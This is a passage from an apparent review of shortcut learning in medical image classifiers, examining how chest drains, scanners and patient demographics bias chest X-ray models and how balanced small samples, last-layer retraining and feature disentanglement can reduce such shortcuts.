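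Kina and Petersen (2026) ran the experiment closest in size to one percent of CheXpert, in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They selected 2,307 training images from CheXpert so that 75 percent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75 percent of the other images did not. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on these images and averaged the results over ten runs.

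The AUC was 0.995 when every pneumothorax in the test set had a drain and no other image did, but 0.226 when the drains were instead on the images without a pneumothorax. Each of these test sets has only about 50 images, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The drains were probably easier to see than usual, because Kina and Petersen selected the images with a drain classifier and kept only those it classified with the highest confidence.

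The network had also learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without drains, which removes the general advantage a drain gives. The AUC was then 0.73 on both test sets. To use this correction, a hospital has to know whether each new patient has a drain.

This network learned its shortcut from the Stanford sample itself, so the experiment shows that a sample of this size can introduce a strong shortcut when drains and disease occur together in it. It does not test whether fine-tuning on such a sample would remove a shortcut learned at another hospital.

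### Predicting the source from an embedding

Predicting an image's source requires only a record of where the image came from, so nobody has to suspect a particular feature first, as they would for a subgroup comparison. The usual method is to train a linear probe to predict the hospital or scanner instead of a disease.

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could identify the source of a chest radiograph from the output of 18 public encoders. They used 20,000 radiographs from 79 sites in the United States. On average, the classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, compared with 0.319 for always guessing the most common manufacturer. For the institution, out of 37, the corresponding accuracies were 0.466 and 0.203. Unlike the network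 Rafferty and Rajan used, these encoders had not been trained to recognise an image's source.

Only three of the 18 encoders are documented as having trained on chest radiographs. Most of the others trained on everyday photographs or microscope images of tissue. Scanner differences must therefore be clear enough in the pixels for a general-purpose encoder to represent them, so finding them in an embedding is not evidence that the encoder learned them from pretraining at a source hospital.

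Nor does it mean that a disease classifier uses them. Let *z* be an image's embedding and *w*·*z* the score that a linear disease classifier gives it. Suppose that taking the same X-ray on another manufacturer's machine would change the embedding by δ. The score then changes by

$$w\cdot(z+\delta)-w\cdot z=w\cdot\delta$$

A source classifier can succeed whenever δ is large compared with the other variation between images, but δ changes the disease score only if *w* gives some weight to its direction. For example, if an embedding has two numbers, one for the lungs and one for the scanner, a disease classifier with weights (1.5, 0) ignores the scanner, even though a source classifier could identify it from the second number.

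Information that a model encodes but doesn't use can still affect a classifier trained later. If one scanner in the target hospital takes most of the images of sick patients, a classifier trained there can learn to give δ some weight. Source prediction indicates which shortcuts are available to such a classifier, but a hospital needs another test to find out whether the classifier uses one.

Failing to predict an attribute from a model's embeddings doesn't prove that the information is absent either. When Sourget and colleagues tried to predict patients' sex from MedCLIP's embeddings, a linear classifier reached an AUC of only 0.59, but a small neural network reached 0.94. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear separation by sex, race or age for any of the models, even though simple classifiers could recover these attributes.

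### The cost of removing source information

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* compares three ways to try to remove excess information about the source from an encoder. Adversarial training penalises the encoder when a second network can guess the source from its embeddings. CORAL makes the embeddings from different sources vary in similar ways. Instance normalisation rescales the features of each image separately, which removes some differences in brightness and contrast.

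Instance normalisation removed the most source information but also reduced accuracy on the medical task the most. Adversarial training had intermediate effects on both, and CORAL had smaller effects. The study reports these results only as a graph, without repeated runs, so the order of the methods is more informative than the exact differences. Its "sources" are folder names in the metadata of OpenI, a public collection of radiographs and reports, and may not correspond to hospitals.

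When one hospital treats sicker patients, some of the features that distinguish its images are signs of illness. A method that removes everything related to the hospital will remove some of those signs too, so it can be expected to lose some accuracy. The penalty also has to be the right size. In a separate test with NIH images as the source and Stanford's as the target, increasing the penalty in adversarial training first raised the AUC at Stanford and then lowered it.

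### Adding a disease to a real radiograph

Editing an image directly tests whether a feature affects the score. RoentMod, the editor built by Cooke and Jung, adds random noise to a radiograph. A generator fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR then removes the noise in steps, guided by a short prompt such as "edema". Adding less noise preserves more of the patient's anatomy.

Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal radiographs. They judged about 93 percent realistic, although the set included no real images for comparison. Six of the findings were each visible in 89 to 99 percent of the images meant to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared less reliably, so Cooke and Jung left them out of the later tests.

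They then gave four existing models normal radiographs and copies of the same images edited to add a disease. Adding one disease also raised the models' scores for others. In Ark+, the least affected of the four, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, a version of Google's CXR Foundation, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose strongly whichever disease was added.

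A model that reports cardiomegaly on the edited images may be correct, because readers saw an enlarged heart in 92 percent of those edited to show edema and in 35 to 50 percent of those edited to show any other disease. A higher score for hernia after edema is added to an image is harder to justify medically. The image editor may also leave traces that readers cannot see. Running the same process with a prompt that asks for no disease would be a useful control.

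Cooke and Jung also used edited images for training. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH radiographs and 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with an existing model trained only on NIH images. The table gives the existing model's AUC first, then the new model's.

| Finding | NIH | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Edema | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
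| Pleural effusion | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 / 0.99 | not tested | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

The new model did better in all but one comparison, though most gains were smaller on data from outside the NIH. Better scores do not prove that a shortcut has gone. The two models differed in more than the synthetic images, and those images also carried information from MIMIC-CXR, because the generator had been trained on it.

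The editing test is more direct, and most of the unwanted changes in score disappeared after retraining. But the same editor, RoentMod, made both the training and the test images, so the network could have learned to handle RoentMod's edits without changing as much on real patients.

Retraining also had the side effect that the new model tended to score a finding too low when another was present. Each edited image was meant to show one added disease, but real patients often have several findings at once. Cooke and Jung suggest adding more than one disease to each training image, or recalibrating the model.

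In these tests, the shortcut is using one disease as a sign of another. Testing whether a model also relies on a hospital's side markers or scanner noise would require an image editor that can add and remove those cues without changing the lungs.

### Controlling how often a cue appears

Juodelyte and colleagues compared ImageNet and RadImageNet starting weights, varying how many of the diseased training images had an added artefact, from none to all. In the chest X-ray experiments with a tag or smoothing, as the artefact became more common among diseased images, the AUC rose on ordinary test images and fell on a reversed test, where only the healthy images had the artefact. A developer who chose between these networks by their ordinary AUC would have favoured the ones with the stronger shortcut.

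The smoothing and noise were too slight to notice by eye, so a radiologist reviewing the training images would probably have missed them. The noise shortcut weakened when Juodelyte and colleagues added noise to both classes and varied only the amount between them. The networks were worse at telling high noise from low noise than at detecting noise at all.

They also tested a naturally occurring cue, the patient's sex. They took 400 NIH radiographs, half of them with atelectasis, and varied how strongly female sex correlated with the disease. Networks pretrained on RadImageNet again relied on the cue less than those pretrained on ImageNet, but the difference was smaller than for tags or smoothing. Pretraining that protects against an artificial mark may therefore protect less against differences in anatomy.

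On chest X-rays, networks trained from random weights mostly learned to predict the larger class, images without a lung mass. They looked robust because their AUC on the reversed test stayed about the same however common the artefact was. On CT scans, where the two classes were equal in size, they did about as badly on the reversed test as the ImageNet networks. A stable score on a shortcut test is a good sign only if the model can also detect the disease.

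These samples are small enough to be relevant to a hospital with few labels. The lung mass experiment used about as many chest radiographs as one percent of the RSNA set. But it had only 83 test images, and its artificial artefacts were simpler than most real ones. The networks learned the shortcut during fine-tuning, as happened with the drains in the Stanford sample. Such experiments show which cues a network can learn under given conditions, but not which ones an existing model has already learned.

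### Sex, race and age

A patient's sex, race and age can act as shortcuts if disease rates differ between groups in the training data. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of this in CXR Foundation, whose pretraining images came mostly from India. They trained classifiers on its embeddings of 76,205 Stanford radiographs and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images.

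The study first found the directions in which each model's embeddings varied most. It then tested whether the embeddings differed between men and women, or between pairs of racial groups, along the three directions that best reflected disease. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed significant differences for CXR Foundation, and four did for the DenseNet.

They then tested whether diagnostic performance differed between groups. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20 percent and calculated Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the CXR Foundation classifiers, J for "no finding" was 6.8 to 7.8 percent lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for Black patients.

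Comparing only AUCs would have hidden much of the sex difference. For "no finding", the AUC was 0.02 lower for women than for men with the DenseNet and with all three CXR Foundation classifiers. But at the chosen threshold, the largest CXR Foundation classifier correctly classified 73 percent of the women without a finding and 81 percent of the men. The DenseNet's figures were 78 and 82 percent. Using the largest CXR Foundation classifier would therefore have led to more unnecessary callbacks for healthy women.

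Glocker and colleagues write that fine-tuning is unlikely to "unlearn" biases, and that biases are more likely to persist if the encoder is frozen. Both expectations are reasonable, but the study could not test them. Google gave access only to CXR Foundation's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could fine-tune its encoder. The DenseNet had different pretraining data, and all its weights were trained at Stanford. Either difference could explain why its results were more even than CXR Foundation's.

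More training of the classifier does not seem to be enough to remove differences between groups. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues tested three encoders, including Google's and RAD-DINO, on more than a million X-rays. They first classified images by their similarity to typical normal and abnormal embeddings, then with a trained classifier made of many decision trees. On frontal images, training raised the AUC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97. Differences between groups remained, and the largest were between age groups, where error rates differed by up to about 0.3.

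Harder images or worse labels could explain a difference between groups without any shortcut, just as they could explain a lower AUC after a move. But harder images should affect radiologists too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports consistently larger differences between groups for a chest X-ray model than for board-certified radiologists reading the same images, so harder images are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

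### When a correction moves to another hospital

Developers can reduce such differences before they release a model, but the improvement may not last when the model moves to another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different settings. Some used ordinary training, and others used methods meant to correct shortcuts, such as giving more weight to the groups with the most errors or removing demographic information from the embedding. The researchers measured fairness as the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease.

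A model can encode a patient's age or race without using it. In this large set of networks, however, differences between groups were often larger when age or race was easier to predict from the embedding. For "no finding", the correlation between how well age could be predicted and the size of the difference between age groups was 0.82. For race and pleural effusion, it was 0.71. These correlations do not prove that the networks used the information, but they are a reason to investigate embeddings that contain a lot of it.

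On Boston images, ordinary networks missed cardiomegaly at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five outside collections without further training. Fairness in Boston correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere in five of 16 combinations of a finding and a demographic attribute, and positively but below 0.5 in another three. In half of the combinations, therefore, choosing the fairest network in Boston would have been an unreliable way to find one that was fair elsewhere.

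One of their examples runs in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a network wrongly reported "no finding" about equally often for sick women and sick men. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that the Stanford results did not predict.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose embeddings contained the least demographic information tended to stay fairer at outside hospitals than models chosen for the smallest fairness gap in Boston. A hospital could compare how much of this information its candidate models contain without diagnostic labels, if it knew its patients' demographics. However, the study tested models without fine-tuning them at the new hospitals. Fine-tuning on one percent of the target hospital's labels could reduce the gaps, or increase them if the sample contains few patients from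 some groups.

### How far these studies are from one percent

The table lists how many labelled images the main studies used to train a disease classifier, and where the suspected shortcut could have come from.

| Study | Labelled images | Possible origin of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Sourget and colleagues | None | Pretraining |
| Juodelyte and colleagues | 248 or 400 for chest X-rays | Fine-tuning sample |
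| Kina and Petersen | 2,307 | Fine-tuning sample |
| Cooke and Jung, retrained model | 65,315 real, 136,000 synthetic | Training data |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69,625 | Pretraining or probe training |
| Glocker and colleagues | 76,205 | Pretraining or classifier training |
| Yang and colleagues | About 250,000 from the source, none from the target | Source hospital |

None of the studies reviewed here measures a natural shortcut before and after fine-tuning on a small sample from another hospital. The studies that used small samples put the shortcut into the sample itself. The studies in which the model could have inherited a shortcut used either no target labels or tens of thousands. The evidence that an inherited shortcut can survive fine-tuning on one percent of the labels therefore still comes from planted watermarks.

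Chest drains would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train one network on NIH images, where most pneumothoraces have a drain, and a second on a selection in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. They could then fine-tune both on one percent of CheXpert. Yang and colleagues give a pneumothorax rate of 8.7 percent for that collection, so the sample would contain about 195 cases. A conflict test before and after fine-tuning would measure how much of the drain shortcut remained. Repeating the fine-tuning and the test with different samples would show how much the result depended on the images drawn.

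The test would need both starting networks because drains may also predict pneumothorax at Stanford. If both networks relied on drains equally after fine-tuning, the Stanford sample would be the likely cause. If the first relied on them more, the difference would probably come from the NIH data. The test would also need reliable drain labels on images without pneumothorax, which the MedCLIP study lacked.

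## Choosing a small sample that removes a shortcut

A hospital that labels a few thousand radiographs can choose which ones to label. The one percent protocol draws them at random, so the sample reproduces whatever link between shortcut and disease exists in the hospital's archive. A balanced sample removes that link by including the shortcut equally often in patients with and without the disease. The sample must include images that contain the shortcut, because fine-tuning does little to change how a model responds to features missing from the fine-tuning images.

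### Two hundred images in four cells

Suppose a hospital wants to adapt a pneumothorax model so that it no longer relies on chest drains. It plans to label 200 images, 50 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Assume that 8.7 percent of its images show a pneumothorax, as in CheXpert, that 80 percent of those have a drain, as in the NIH test images, and that 5 percent of the images without a pneumothorax have a drain. The last figure is a guess, because reliable counts of drains in patients without pneumothorax are hard to find.

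| Cell | Share of archive | Random 200 | Random 2,240 | Balanced 200 | Images to search for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 7.0% | 14 | 156 | 50 | 720 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 1.7% | 3 or 4 | 39 | 50 | 2,870 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 4.6% | 9 | 102 | 50 | 1,100 |
| Neither | 86.7% | 173 | 1,943 | 50 | 58 |

The rarest cell is pneumothorax without a drain. Finding 50 such images would require searching about 2,870 images on average, or about 3,600 to be 95 percent sure of finding enough. A text search of the reports could pick out the 250 or so with a pneumothorax, so someone would need to check only those images for drains. If only 1 percent of the hospital's images showed a pneumothorax, the search would have to cover 25,000.

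For a linear classifier in which the drain is otherwise unrelated to the lung features, the best drain weight on a random sample is

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 4.3$$

On the balanced sample, both fractions are 0.5/0.5 and the best weight is zero. Labelling ten times as many random images would only make the estimate of 4.3 more precise, so the model would rely on drains as much as before.

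Balancing has two drawbacks. Half of the images in the balanced sample show a pneumothorax, so the hospital has to correct the model's scores for prevalence afterwards, which turns a score of 0.50 into about 0.09. The model also stops using a cue that usually predicts the right answer at this hospital, so its AUC on ordinary images may fall.

### Partial balance and edited pairs

A sample can help without being balanced. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 1,024 photographs of faces to detect bags under the eyes. Half of the people in the test photographs were women, but women made up only 20 percent of those with bags. When women also made up 20 percent of the people with bags in the fine-tuning sample, a network with image-only pretraining reached an AUC of 0.88, but its false positive rate was 0.46 higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30 percent narrowed the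 gap to 0.27 and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40 percent, the gap fell to 0.05 and the AUC to 0.85.

A hospital that can't find more images of the rare kind can give the ones it has more weight in training. In the same task, reweighting to 30 percent reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.34, and reweighting to 40 percent reduced it to 0.17, with an AUC of 0.86. This was less effective than collecting new images, and it would be harder with drains. Giving the four cells equal weight in a random sample of 2,240 images would mean counting each of the 39 pneumothoraces without a drain about 14 times as much as an average image, and a network could easily memorise 39 images. Reweighting also can't help when a cell has no images.

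Cohen-Wang and colleagues used an even smaller sample to fine-tune a CLIP model to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces in which 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men. A network trained on CelebA can therefore use gender as a shortcut. They took 32 photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. The editor also tended to change skin tone and eye colour, so they kept only its changes to the hair.

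After fine-tuning on these 64 images, the model was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Robustness here meant accuracy in the worst of the four groups (blond or not, man or woman), relative to what the model's overall accuracy would predict. The edited pairs also worked better than a sample of unedited photographs balanced by group. For radiographs, the closest equivalent is RoentMod's pairs, each made up of a normal image and a copy with a disease added.

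The count of 64 images excludes those used for tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 samples from a pool of 16,000 images. They also did not plant a gender shortcut in CLIP before fine-tuning, so their experiment shows how to avoid learning one from the fine-tuning data, which is easier than removing an existing one. A sample of only women was enough to avoid the shortcut in their experiment, but when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a network that already associated men with old age, a sample of only women left the association in place.

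### Balancing against an inherited shortcut

Salman and colleagues also tested whether training on a balanced sample removes a shortcut planted in the source data. They added the yellow square from their dog photographs to target images at random, so that it was equally common in every class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but a linear probe did not remove it completely.

A probe can fail when the encoder merges the lung feature and the watermark into one number, as in the earlier example, *z* = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂. Suppose half of the target images in each class now have a watermark, and the lung feature still agrees with the label in 82 percent of all target images. The best linear probe with an intercept gives *z* a weight of only 0.18.

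| Image | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs, no watermark | −1 | 0.35 |
| Diseased lungs, no watermark | 1 | 0.43 |
| Healthy lungs, watermark | 4 | 0.57 |
| Diseased lungs, watermark | 6 | 0.65 |

When the probe was trained on images without watermarks, it gave healthy lungs with a watermark a score of 0.998. Training on a balanced sample lowers this score to 0.57, which is still higher than the score for diseased lungs without a watermark. The probe can only shrink the watermark and lung features together. Full fine-tuning can reduce the watermark feature's value of 5 inside the encoder while keeping the lung feature.

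Balancing also speeds up the correction. In the simpler example, where the separate watermark weight starts at 5, the weight falls only to 4.8 after 100 steps if 5 percent of the images have a watermark, but to about 2.8 if half do.

In a second test, Salman and colleagues adapted the network that associated men with old age using photographs of both men and women, balanced by age. The network was still biased when the encoder was frozen. The main text describes equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the plotted results come from a sample that was 80 percent women.

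These results suggest a follow-up to Palepu and Beam's experiment. Someone could draw their symbols at random on half of the Stanford images before fine-tuning the marked networks. If the results on photographs also hold for X-rays, full fine-tuning would then weaken the shortcut far more than it did on unmarked images.

### Deep feature reweighting

Linear probes on balanced data have done very well in other tests. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

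1. Train a network on all the data in the usual way, without labels for the shortcut.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Sort a small labelled set into groups by class and shortcut. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the embeddings of these images, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

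Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights. They claim that a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the real features too, and that the problem is mainly how the last layer weighs them.

The main evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training pictures. There are four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the smallest has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Reweighting raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds, and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 percent on CelebA, because the shortcut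 gives the right answer for most images.

In a more direct test, they trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4 percent, but rose to 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. Palepu and Beam's marked supervised network behaved similarly.

The claim has limits even in the original paper. Some of the test images had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the vehicle in training, the encoder kept too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to tell cars from trucks well. Subtle signs of disease next to an obvious mark could pose the same problem.

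### A medical test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46 percent of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images. Their balanced set had 240 images, 60 in each group, about the size of the pneumothorax sample above. The table gives accuracy in each group, averaged over five runs.

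| Group | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group, improved by more than 21 points. Much of this gain seems to come from the network classifying lesions as malignant more readily. Malignant lesions made up 12 percent of the training images but half of the balanced set, and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points. Average accuracy across the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent.

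The figures for patches are odd too. Before reweighting, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, although a network that used patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done much worse on malignant lesions with patches. After reweighting, the network classified both benign and malignant lesions more accurately with a patch than without one. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case filling an empty cell with edited images introduced a new shortcut.

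Le and colleagues also looked at what individual numbers in the embedding responded to. Some responded only to patches, and reweighting removed them. Others responded only to the lesion. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and reweighting kept some of these. They behave like *z* in the worked example. The evidence is a handful of activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate, but it fits Salman and colleagues' finding that a probe leaves some of the bias.

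If the last layer's features are too mixed, earlier layers may have cleaner ones. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the balanced classifier on features selected from every layer. On a different collection of skin images, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.3 to 69.7 percent, a gain that could be chance given the spread over five runs. It rose from 86.0 to 88.6 percent on CelebA and fell from 92.8 to 90.9 percent on Waterbirds. These results are weak evidence that earlier layers solve the problem.

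### When freezing the encoder helps

Freezing the encoder can help when the target sample is biased. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital and tried to detect heart failure from an extremely biased training sample. In one version, for example, all the patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all the others were younger. In the test set, heart failure had no link to age.

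To solve this, they first trained the network to diagnose pneumonia, a related task without the bias, and then trained only the last layer on the biased heart failure data. The two diagnoses share some signs, such as fluid in the lungs. The table gives the AUC for heart failure when the training data linked the condition to each of five attributes.

| Pretraining | Layers trained on biased data | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
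|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | Last | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then unbiased pneumonia | Last | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The middle two rows use the same pretraining, so the difference between them shows the effect of freezing. This effect was largest for body mass index, at 0.13, and almost zero for sex. With only 111 test patients, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the best result with the age bias runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

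Freezing all but the last layer reduced the model's reliance on the patient's sex but did not eliminate it. Jabbour and colleagues measured how well each model's heart failure score predicted sex. A model that ignored sex would have an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.92 for the ImageNet model and 0.84 for the model pretrained on pneumonia. A last layer has about a thousand weights, which is enough to extract information about sex from features learned for another purpose.

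They then biased the pretraining data as well, by blurring each image at one of two strengths and varying how closely the strength matched the pneumonia label. The method still worked when the link was weak, but when the link was strong and the difference in blur was easy to detect, the AUC fell close to that of a network trained entirely on the biased heart failure data.

Freezing the encoder limits what the target sample can change. This is useful if the pretraining is sound and the sample is biased, because the encoder can't learn a new shortcut from the sample. If the pretraining is biased, the old shortcut stays in the encoder, and even a balanced sample may not correct for it. A hospital that distrusts the source model should therefore balance its sample and fine-tune the whole network. Training only a probe on the frozen encoder makes more sense for a hospital that trusts the source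 model but can't balance its sample.

### Separating disease from the shortcut

Another approach trains the encoder to represent the shortcut and the disease separately. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several such methods. In one test, on CheXpert, the disease was pleural effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They selected training images so that 95 percent paired each sex with a particular effusion status and 5 percent had the opposite pairing. The reversed test set swapped these proportions.

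The networks split each embedding into two parts, one for predicting effusion and one for predicting sex. Three of the methods add a penalty when the parts are related, which they measure with distance correlation (zero only if the parts are independent), mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy. Adversarial training uses a single embedding and adds a penalty when the patient's sex can be predicted from it. Rebalancing repeats images from the rare combinations during training. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the features used for effusion, where chance is 50 percent.

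| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, reversed test | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
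| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

Rebalancing alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Adding distance correlation raised the reversed score from 0.84 to 0.85, well within the variation between runs, but the distance correlation term removed most of the remaining information about sex, which could matter if someone later trains another classifier on the same features. Mutual information worked without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing and 3 minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation.

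Rebalancing is a sensible first thing to try for a hospital with few labels. Müller and Berens trained small networks from random weights on samples drawn from about 100,000 images, so their results provide little evidence about whether the more complicated methods work with a few hundred images or on a shortcut the model has already learned.

### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

The main objection to balancing is that someone must first identify the shortcut and label the images for it. In the CheXpert comparison, every method for reducing the shortcut relied on labels for the patient's sex.

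Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every method in this field uses labels for the shortcut, if only to choose settings, and that theirs needs them for just a small set of images. This answers the complaint about labelling effort, since checking a few hundred images for drains is a modest job, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has identified.

Some methods try to find the rare groups from a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy was 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and 81.1 percent on CelebA, below the 92.9 and 88.3 percent they reached with a balanced set. Just Train Twice also still used shortcut labels to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method that reduces the need for such labels by retraining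 the last layer with more weight on high-loss held-out images.

A model's errors are a poor guide to shortcuts in chest X-rays because so many of the labels are wrong, as Rafferty and Rajan's audit showed. A method that gives more weight to images the model appears to get wrong would also give more weight to mislabelled ones. It would also miss a source hospital's watermark that never appears in the target images, because the watermark would cause no errors there.

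Jabbour and colleagues' method can be used without knowing what is wrong with the target sample, but it requires pretraining without the same bias, which is hard to confirm when the shortcut is unknown.

A hospital could also balance for several suspected shortcuts, but each one doubles the number of cells. Adding sex and view position to pneumothorax and drains makes 16 cells, or 800 images at 50 per cell. If a tenth of the pneumothoraces without drains fell into the rarest combination of sex and view, the hospital would have to search about 29,000 images to fill that cell. Müller and Berens warn that a model may also switch to another shortcut once training has removed the first.

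Balancing by scanner or department is more practical, because the archive already records where each image came from. If the sample has the same proportion of diseased images from every scanner, a mark found only on one scanner's images no longer predicts disease, even if nobody has noticed the mark. This works only for marks that occur in the hospital's own archive. To remove a shortcut based on marks from the source hospital, the target hospital would need some of the source's images, or a description of the marks good enough to copy them onto its own images.
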